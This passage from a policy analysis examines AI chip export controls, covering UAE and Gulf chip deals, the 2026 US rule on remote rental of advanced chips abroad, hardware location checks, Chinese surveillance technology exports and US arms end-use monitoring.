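American officials could detect this kind of misuse only if their live view included the content of the work, or at least a reliable description of its purpose. G42 says the system will show "authorized end-use" but does not say in how much detail. The UAE might well refuse to share such information. Semafor reports that the UAE and other countries already saw the US Cloud Act, which lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad, as eroding their control over their own data.

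Officials would also need a rule that prohibits the use they had found. The July rule keeps the general restrictions in part 744 of the US export regulations, which mainly concern weapons, military and intelligence uses, and specific foreign parties. It lifts some of those restrictions for missile systems in the UAE and approves the country's armed forces as chip recipients. None of these provisions gives an outsider a clear standard for deciding when domestic surveillance would breach the agreement.

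G42 keeps the logs, so an engineer who found an abusive project by a security agency would be reporting it to a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. American companies operating in Qatar or the UAE would be in a better position because they could investigate under their own terms of use and suspend the customer, though doing so would risk a valuable relationship.

The public conditions also include few requirements for incident response or model updates. Under the 2025 reporting requirements, G42 and Humain may have to tell BIS about a break-in. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI could update any model it hosts itself. But if G42 or Humain installed an open-weight model on its own chips, the published terms would not require the company to replace it with a safer version.

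### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The most relevant promise about misuse comes from an older deal between two companies, Microsoft and G42. In April 2024 they announced a $1.5 billion partnership, together with what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

The agreement is between Microsoft and G42, despite its name. Microsoft (2024) says the companies developed it in close consultation with both governments and that it gives those governments assurances. According to Microsoft's summary, the agreement is binding and commits the companies to apply "world-class best practices" to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly, and to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The UAE Embassy also lists data protection among the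 subjects covered.

Neither company appears to have published the full text, so what "responsible AI" requires is unclear. A promise to obey the law adds little where no law forbids the harmful use. Best practices could go further, for example by ruling out certain kinds of surveillance, but only if the agreement specifies the practices and who decides whether G42 has followed them.

The public descriptions also leave enforcement unclear. Microsoft and G42 can presumably hold each other to the contract. A government that has not signed a contract usually cannot sue under it unless the contract gives it that right, and neither can a person harmed by a system running on the companies' joint infrastructure. The US government has indirect leverage because it can withhold chips.

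Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) announces new responsible AI centres in Abu Dhabi and reports that the companies were carrying out their commitments with "support and oversight" from both governments. That oversight could mean anything from regular inspections to an occasional briefing.

G42 has a separate policy, the Frontier AI Safety Framework, which Intelligent CIO Middle East says includes incident response, internal audits and yearly external reviews. These measures are closer to the missing duties than anything in the public chip conditions, but they are voluntary. An audit of how G42 develops and deploys AI also would not necessarily examine what a government customer does with it.

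### The buyers' case and the call for publication

The UAE argues that it has earned this degree of trust. Its embassy points out that GlobalFoundries, a UAE-backed chip maker, has made sensitive chips for the US military for over 15 years. The UAE also signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009, and it lets American customs officers inspect travellers in Abu Dhabi before they fly. The ambassador said the country was not hedging on its choice of American technology, and G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023.

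The UAE also has a lot to lose if the United States stops deliveries, because it is paying for much of this infrastructure and has promised matching investment in American data centres. G42 says it built its security to "meet and exceed license conditions". If the live view works as described, American officials would know more about chips in Abu Dhabi than they usually do about those held by other foreign buyers.

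The case on diversion is fairly strong, because cutting off Chinese partners and opening chip records to inspection both address the fear that American technology will end up in China. These steps reveal little about how a government will treat people at home, and the embassy does not offer any outside check on that.

Soliman supports the chip sales but wants the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements. He calls the current wording a "vague mandate" and argues that chip makers and data centre operators need clear rules before they invest at scale. Public standards would also hold every trusted partner to the same level of site security, cybersecurity and protection against leaks to restricted countries.

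His reasons are mostly commercial, but publication would also help address misuse. Outsiders could see whether the requirements forbid any harmful uses, whether serious incidents must be reported to BIS, and whether the conditions remained in force after the July rule. Commerce could publish the duties while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as network layouts.

G42 has its own reason to want the requirements disclosed. It hopes that other members of Pax Silica, the US-led economic security group that the UAE joined in January 2026, will copy its framework, which would be hard to do without seeing the requirements.

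## The US rule on remote use of chips abroad

The Gulf conditions bind only a few named companies. In November 2026 the United States began requiring any data centre in the world that uses advanced American chips to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This requirement can take effect years after the chips are delivered.

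### The rental gap

Until then, US export rules treated renting a chip very differently from buying one. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that exporters could not send to China without a licence.

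It was harder for a Chinese company to get around the rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary than by renting them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent chips freely from a nearby data centre, but an exporter would have needed a licence to sell it the same chips.

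ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used this gap to gain access to more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips in Norway (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, made the deal with Nscale, a British cloud company, and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share listing.

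The Megaspeed case drew the most attention. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, and American and Singaporean authorities are investigating it. But until November such data centres could legally serve Chinese companies like Alibaba and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

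NVIDIA had already begun to limit these rentals. A week before the rule came out, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that NVIDIA's cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota applies to computing capacity, a partner with 10,000 chips could still rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers.

### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, which means that BIS put it into force before taking public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a BIS rule. President Trump was leaving for a summit in China that day, and the Commerce Secretary was under pressure to tighten chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*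 (2026).

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, based on how a data centre will use them, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

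Other parts of export law exempt some foreign products that contain only a little American technology. BIS ruled out that exemption here (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Building American chips into a foreign company's server therefore does not remove the duty.

The duty also applies to changes after delivery. If a data centre starts supplying significant computing to a company from an embargoed country, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale. For example, if a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 chips to a local start-up and a Chinese group then buys the start-up, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.

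Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. It also gives operators a reason to learn what their customers are doing, since an operator that relies on it needs some evidence that the chips are ranking videos rather than training a new language model.

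The rule separately requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The exemption for US-owned companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster's account places the duty to report on the party that exports or transfers the chips.

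The rental rule still applies to American companies that use this exception. An American cloud company in Singapore can receive chips without a destination licence, but it still needs a licence to supply significant computing to a Chinese customer. A Singaporean competitor needs a licence both to receive the chips and to supply the computing.

### The threshold in chips

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, which measures a chip's calculating speed adjusted for precision. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of each number it uses. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts.

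NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS uses the lower figure. The sum is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

As a check, a January rule from BIS (2026) lists the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100, among chips rated below 21,000. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them in a data centre would reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold, so Nscale would need a licence to continue that service unless the recommender exemption covers it.

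The threshold is small by industry standards. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 760 chips would fill 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt of power. The first phase of Stargate UAE will have 200 megawatts.

Even so, a customer just under the threshold, with about 760 chips, could run dozens of copies of a large finished model. One eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with 500 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The rule will therefore probably be much better at preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad than from using them there. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt in roughly this way, by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

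BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unit, so splitting an order between buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to a Chinese developer would together exceed the limit. But a developer might be able to avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

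The threshold's effect also depends on whether BIS counts customers separately or together. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

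TPP also measures a chip's speed rather than the total work it does, so a customer that rents 700 H100s for a year would stay under the limit, while one that rents 800 for a week would apparently exceed it.

### What the operator owes the United States

In a traditional export, the most important decision comes before delivery, when the seller checks the buyer. The new rule makes a foreign operator keep checking its customers for as long as it rents out the chips. The operator owes this duty to the United States, even if the data centre, its owner and all its customers are in other countries.

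The operator is a sensible choice for this duty because it manages the customers' accounts. But a customer's ownership can be hard to trace. An operator that saw only the name "Spring" on a contract would have to investigate to find ByteDance, and there may be several holding companies in different countries between a customer and its ultimate parent. The operator also has little commercial reason to check thoroughly when, as with Nscale, one customer provides most of its revenue.

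BIS can put an operator on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties, or temporarily ban exports to it, but it cannot switch off the operator's chips. Either step would hurt a company that needs new chips every year or two more than one that has all the chips it wants, at least until the second company's hardware breaks.

BIS has also threatened that if a government tolerates evasion by operators based in its country, the United States may restrict imports from that country, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export control system. This gives the importing state a reason to enforce an American rule on its own companies. Two days after the announcement, Malaysia told its data centres that they must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre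 investment since 2021, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute.

Singapore responded more cautiously. Its ministries said they were studying the rule and discussing its scope with American officials, and that they did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. However, its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation of Super Micro, an American server supplier, despite repeated requests. The United States now expects importing states to help enforce its rule, but BIS's summary contains no promise to help them investigate American vendors in return.

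SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and it reports that NVIDIA told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of that business presumably involved the Chinese customers BIS was targeting. But local operators with no Chinese customers also need licences for new chips, while American competitors in the same country do not.

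### Customers, uses and models

BIS justifies the rule partly by what AI models could do, naming weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. But whether an operator needs a licence depends on where its customers are headquartered and how much computing they rent. Neither BIS's summary nor the two law firms' accounts mention any requirement to test a model, limit what it will do, report a serious incident or install an update.

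Suppose a Brazilian company with no foreign owners rents 5,000 chips in São Paulo. It downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and sells the result as a hacking service. Even if the operator checked the company's ownership perfectly, it would find nothing that required a licence under the rental rule. General US restrictions on weapons and military uses might apply in an extreme case, but they would not require the operator to routinely check what the model was doing.

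BIS could also attach safety conditions to the licences it requires for the five countries. For example, it could require a local operator in Brazil to investigate reports of misuse or to keep its models up to date. BIS has not announced any such conditions, and they would not apply to American-owned operators, which do not need the licence.

BIS came somewhat closer to regulating models in January 2026, when it began to consider case-by-case approval of sales of chips such as the H200 to China. According to the law firm Fenwick, the conditions include a check that the buyer and its cloud customers will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone they have not disclosed to BIS. They also must not give prohibited users remote access to such models. The conditions thus cover models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves, but they limit who receives a model and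 do not set rules for how it responds to a dangerous request.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a broader approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before the administration left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. It also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

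That figure helps show how low the new rental threshold is. Running at 40% of top speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

Data centre companies could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that in exchange they would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* concluded that this system would close the rental gap by pushing data centres to cut ties with China and giving the US government a better view of them.

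In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also advised cloud providers to ask customers in certain cases whether they intended to export a model. The provider should then either apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so.

BIS never enforced any of this. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of it, including the control on model weights, so a vendor that wants to install a closed model at a disconnected site abroad no longer has to consider that control. BIS can still require a licence from a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June, but this gives vendors and buyers little warning.

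### What hardware can verify

Some members of Congress want the chips themselves to provide evidence of their location. The Chip Security Act's location checks were still a proposal in early December. They would become law through the annual defence bill only if the final text includes them and is enacted.

A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

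This method works well for ruling places out, because a smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but cannot make the signal travel faster. It depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine near the server. It is also imprecise. A circle of 750 kilometres around Singapore includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia, so an inspector might still have to visit to find out which data centre has the chip.

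The fact that a chip sends no signal also doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled it. The chip may be broken, in storage, or at a military site with no outside connection. For chips at military sites like this, the exporting state would have to rely on inspections, much as it does when it checks on exported weapons.

Location checks also don't detect remote rental, since a chip in Norway rented to ByteDance would still be correctly located in Norway. Data on computing use, like that collected by G42, might help show whether a customer had crossed the threshold, but it could not identify the customer's parent company.

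Some newer AI chips can also produce a signed record that they are genuine and running approved low-level software. With similar checks on the rest of the server, an operator could prove that a machine had loaded a particular version of a model. This could help a vendor confirm that a customer had installed a safety update, or help an exporting state confirm that a site was running the agreed model. However, these records don't show how the model is used, so a hospital and a secret police force running the same version could produce identical ones. To tell them apart, someone would need to see their requests or know what they did with the answers, and G42's planned tracking system may not provide that information either.

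## Chinese AI and surveillance exports

American export rules mainly control who gets advanced chips. China, the other large supplier, has long exported finished systems for policing and running cities, which buyers could misuse in obvious ways. Many of these sales are part of the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road programme for building infrastructure abroad. Chinese companies now also offer AI chips, cloud services and models. The Chinese government holds that the importing state should decide how to use what it buys.

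### Safe cities

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells "safe city" systems that connect street cameras to a police command centre. Some also recognise faces and number plates, watch crowds or monitor social media. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found 73 agreements in 52 countries in public sources up to September 2019. The total includes memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and a single agreement could cover one housing development or an entire country.

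Other counts vary widely. Greitens (2020) compares three reports, which found Chinese surveillance technology in 18, 43 and 52 countries, with Huawei's statement that its systems served over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. The researchers could count only the deals they found in public sources, and Huawei had a commercial reason to give a high number.

Of the 73 Huawei agreements, 44% were in countries that Freedom House, an American democracy group, rated "partly free" and 27% were in countries it rated "not free". In 2018 about 30% of all countries were partly free and 25% were not free, so Huawei's customers were unusual mainly in how many were partly free. A country's income predicted a purchase about as well as its political freedom did, and CSIS thinks low prices were part of the appeal.

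Huawei also hosts government records. By April 2021, CSIS had counted 70 Huawei agreements in 41 countries for cloud or online government services, according to Axios' *Huawei's cloud services find government buyers* (2021). A ministry that stores its records with Huawei may depend on the company's security fixes for many years, because replacing the equipment is expensive.

Chinese state banks financed some of the camera systems. Starting in 2011, Huawei and the state-owned company CEIEC built a national network in Ecuador called ECU-911, and the government paid with Chinese loans backed by oil. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the footage also went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following political opponents. Huawei replied that it supplies the technology and takes no part in deciding how governments use it.

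A vendor can also shift responsibility to other suppliers. In Myanmar's capital, the government installed 335 Huawei cameras along with software that scans faces and number plates and alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. Huawei said it had not provided the recognition software, but Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep* argues that the software would be useless without the cameras. Both statements can be true. Huawei could not have corrected a false match in another company's software, but it could have asked what the cameras were for before selling them.

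Buyers have little independent evidence that the systems reduce crime. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. According to CSIS, Kenyan police figures show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. These figures contradict Huawei's claim, but they do not prove that the cameras failed, because crime reports can rise when people trust the police more.

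### Uganda and Zambia

In Uganda, Huawei employees were accused of helping the government spy. The Ugandan police bought a $126 million camera network from Huawei and ran it themselves, while Huawei technicians worked at police headquarters in Kampala. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that a surveillance unit in the same building had spent days trying to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. The unit had spyware but could not get in, so its officers asked the Huawei technicians, who succeeded within two days, according to a senior officer. The police then stopped Wine's planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

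The newspaper reported that Huawei employees based at Zambia's telecoms regulator helped officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised President Edgar Lungu, and helped the police locate the bloggers.

The Journal based its account on interviews with security officials and, in Uganda, on internal police documents that named the engineers. It found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about or approved the help. It also did not find that anything particular about Huawei's equipment had made the spying possible, and the employees had used other companies' products as well.

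Huawei completely rejected the allegations and said its code of conduct forbids employees to compromise customer or user data or break any law. Both governments also denied the report, although a spokesman for Zambia's governing party had told the Journal that the regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread "fake news". No prosecution became public in Uganda, Zambia or China.

If the officers' account is right, the technicians broke an existing Huawei rule. Huawei was left to investigate itself, because Wine could hardly expect the Ugandan police to investigate help they had asked for, and the Chinese government had no public procedure for hearing his complaint.

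The case also suggests that a vendor can still learn how a customer uses a system that the customer runs itself. Even without remote access, the vendor may have staff on site who install updates and repair faults. They can notice misuse that would not appear in any log, but they need someone outside the local office to report it to.

The camera network caused a separate dispute. In November 2020 the police arrested Wine again, and dozens of people died in the protests that followed. Quartz reported at the time that police used the cameras to find suspects, and the police said they were looking for rioters. The same footage could help solve a violent crime or identify peaceful protesters, and an outsider couldn't tell which the police were doing without knowing how they chose their suspects.

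### Which governments buy, and when

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, assembled a much larger set of deals. They started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on government surveillance, then used software to search company websites and news reports for other sales, and research assistants checked the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, only about 15% of the total, and the United States had 215. Of the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

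The researchers compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods to account for the possibility that a country buys Chinese surveillance technology only because it buys a lot from China. China was about as likely as other exporters to sell those other goods to any given country, after adjusting for distance and the size of the two economies. China's likelihood of having a surveillance AI deal was 47 percentage points higher than that pattern would predict.

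The researchers then divided the buyers into mature democracies and all other governments. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such difference.

Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted their own sales. IBM excluded certain types of regime, Microsoft excluded police departments and Google excluded all governments. These bans do not explain why China's exports leaned towards less democratic governments, because the exports already did so before the first ban in 2018. Aid from China does not seem to explain the pattern either, because countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. This suggests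 that buyers' demand mattered more than state finance, although loans made some projects possible.

The timing of the purchases also suggests that some governments wanted the technology for political control. Beraja and colleagues used news reports to measure protests and other unrest, and found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more of the technology from China in years of greater unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7 percentage points higher, or 9 to 10 points after adjusting for trends within each country. The 7-point figure is only marginally significant. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but purchases of American surveillance AI did not.

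The systems' effects after delivery are much harder to determine. Election quality declined in less democratic countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The researchers think a government's decision to tighten control may have led to both the purchases and the decline, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain association for purchases from the United States.

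They also compared how many of these governments later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that bought more than the median amount during unrest, 1 did, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five.

A company's announcement of a sale does not show whether the police ever turned the cameras on or whom they arrested. The researchers knew the price of only about 5% of the deals, so they usually count a small trial the same as a national network. Measuring the effect on repression would require comparing similar cities with and without the systems, using records of searches and arrests. The police usually hold those records, but a supplier could make independent researchers' access to them a condition of sale.

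### From cameras to data centres

In August 2026 Huawei offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. It proposed 1,408 of its most advanced Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips for running them, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Together the chips would have the computing power of a few hundred of NVIDIA's best, close to the US rental threshold. That is too little to train a leading model, but analysing video from a city's cameras takes far less computing.

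Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi newspaper that carried Bloomberg's report on the bid, wrote that the centres were for military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. Both companies have been on the US trade blacklist since 2019. They offered to use a national population database to help recognise people and vehicles, and to show officials the whole city on one screen. Their 102-page presentation included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples of video applications.

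In Myanmar, Huawei could say that someone else had supplied the recognition software, but it could not say so in Egypt, where it and iFlytek would have supplied both the chips and the applications. The two companies also could not plausibly claim later that they had not expected the authorities to track people, though they might still argue that tracking people with a government's approval is not misuse.

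The US State Department tried to organise a rival bid from NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft. In September Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre that will use NVIDIA technology, as Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. Egypt had also just issued a joint declaration with China on cooperation in AI, cloud computing, data centres and chips, according to Queiroz (2026) in *China e Egito fecham aliança para data centers, chips, IA e minerais*.

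It was unclear in August whether the United States would forbid the kinds of surveillance described in Huawei's bid. AI chips bound for Egypt have needed American approval since 2023, so the United States could make such a ban a condition of approval. Without that condition, Egypt could run similar recognition software on American chips, and replacing the Chinese supplier would do little for the people under surveillance.

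As of September, Malaysia was considering Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million but had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The United States had warned in 2025 that using these chips anywhere could violate its export rules, so a buyer that chooses Chinese hardware partly to avoid American conditions may still face an American legal claim. The project is meant to keep national data under Malaysian control, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). That would also leave much of the monitoring of the system to Malaysian operators.

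Chinese companies have signed dozens of technology agreements in the Gulf since 2018 but have won much smaller contracts than their American competitors. Lee found that many of the agreements concern surveillance or city services. Alibaba Cloud works on Saudi smart-city projects, and the facial recognition company SenseTime supplied AI for a large festival in Riyadh. Companies have not disclosed the terms of many of these deals, so outsiders cannot tell who would have to respond to a data leak or a wrongful identification.

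Huawei has also begun selling computing power without shipping chips. In November 2026, a $150 million cluster of Ascend 950DT chips opened in southern China to serve foreign customers, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). On 30 November, Huawei Cloud put its Ascend 950 computing service on sale overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

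The Chinese operator of such a cluster has the same control as any vendor that runs its own cloud region, and the site is also under the Chinese government's authority. If a foreign police force used the service to hunt for dissidents, the operator could not claim that it had no control over the equipment. The buyer would also have to send its data to another country, which a government like Malaysia's is trying to avoid.

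Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 leave the supplier with the least control. *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima Melissa, 2026) counts the spread of Chinese models, critical minerals and investment in digital infrastructure among the most important links between China's AI ambitions and Africa. An African ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on Huawei's servers or on American chips, and unless it paid for support, nobody abroad would have to tell it about a dangerous flaw.

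### What Chinese law and lenders require

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has much in common with American law. It covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Exporters must document the end user and end use, and the end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without Chinese permission. Officials can check whether end users keep that promise and can restrict exports to those that break it.

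The Chinese authorities' criteria for granting an export licence include China's security and interests, its international obligations, the destination and the end use. China's export control law does not expressly tell them to consider whether a government will use the item against its own citizens. The law applies mainly to listed items, with a wider duty where an export might threaten China's security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A city camera system could easily fall outside both the list and the wider duty.

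The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, calls for risk testing, shared information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. If China made these measures conditions of export, Huawei would have duties resembling three of the four at issue here: misuse, monitoring and incident response. But the plan is not binding, and it does not say which company or government must carry out these measures.

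Chinese lenders attach detailed conditions to their loans, mostly to protect repayment. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 developing countries and found broad confidentiality clauses, bank accounts that the lender could use as security, and clauses that let the lender cancel the loan or demand early repayment. A lender with those powers could also require an independent audit of a camera network. Confidentiality would weaken that requirement, because citizens cannot hold their government to terms they are not allowed to read.

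### Non-interference

Non-interference in other countries' internal affairs has been a stated principle of Chinese foreign policy since the 1950s. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative applies it to AI exports, under which suppliers should respect the sovereignty of other countries and "strictly abide by their laws". On this view, the importing state answers to its own courts and people for what its police do, and a foreign supplier should not supervise the police.

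There is a serious case for this. The importing government has legal authority over the police and the operator, and its citizens may be able to remove it, which they cannot do with a foreign government or vendor. Foreign monitoring also raises the same fear as the French dispute over health records on Microsoft's cloud, where critics worried that US authorities could access the data.

American warnings about China can also seem selective. In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Jili (2026) accepts that surveillance systems can make intrusive monitoring normal and deepen a buyer's dependence, but argues that Chinese products are part of a much wider global market in intrusive tools. Jili argues that most governments want to choose from several suppliers without siding with the United States or China. They also buy Chinese technology for purposes other than policing. For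 example, Ethiopian forecasters use a Chinese platform to warn of droughts and flash floods, according to *AI, broadband and drones* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The principle works badly when the importing government itself misuses the system. Myanmar had no surveillance or data protection law when the cameras went up, so a supplier's promise to obey local law would have given people little protection. If Huawei's technicians did help break into Wine's messages, they became involved in Uganda's internal affairs on the government's side.

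China does not apply the principle to every condition on use, either. Under its own export law, foreign buyers of controlled items are asked to promise how they will use them, and Chinese officials may check. China and its critics therefore disagree about which harms justify such conditions. China accepts them for threats to its own security but has not extended them to the repression of a buyer's citizens.

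Several useful duties would not require China to settle that disagreement. Huawei can warn a customer about a security flaw and supply a fix without judging how the customer runs its police. It can also forbid its technicians to break into anyone's phone and let an outside investigator examine complaints that they did.

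## Arms transfers: monitoring weapons after delivery

Arms exporters have long faced the problem of keeping some control over a dangerous product once a foreign government has it. The United States is the world's largest arms supplier, and its law requires officials to check on weapons after delivery. It transferred a record $117.9 billion in weapons, services and other military support in fiscal year 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). American officials can count delivered weapons fairly well when they have enough staff and can reach the sites, but they are much worse at finding out how foreign governments use them.

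### What the buyer promises

A foreign government can buy American weapons from the US government, receive them as aid, or buy them from a company with a State Department licence. The Arms Export Control Act and a similar law on foreign aid limit what the recipient may do with them.

The recipient may use the weapons only for agreed purposes. If the agreement names none, the Act's list applies, which includes internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The recipient may not transfer the weapons without American consent, and it must protect them about as well as the US military would. In the terms used for AI, using the weapons for a purpose that isn't allowed is misuse, and transferring them without consent is diversion. "Internal security" is broad enough that a government sending armoured vehicles against protesters can plausibly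 claim that purpose.

Under the consent rule, an owner who wants to transfer a weapon must follow the process in *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring*, part of the manual of DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages government-to-government transfers. The owner tells the State Department what it wants to transfer, to whom and why, and gives serial numbers for the most significant equipment. The new recipient's government must promise to respect the same limits on use, security and further transfer, and the official who signs must be able to bind the whole government. If the recipient is a private company, both the company and the government with authority over it must give assurances. Owners also need consent to change what a weapon is used for, even to put it in a museum.

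Section 40A of the Act requires the President to run a monitoring programme that gives, as far as practicable, "reasonable assurance" that recipients are keeping their promises on use, transfer and security. The Act also requires sales agreements to preserve the US government's right to verify credible reports that a buyer has used a weapon for an unauthorised purpose. American officials therefore have a clear legal basis for investigating misuse, which the published conditions for chips in the Gulf do not provide.

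### Golden Sentry

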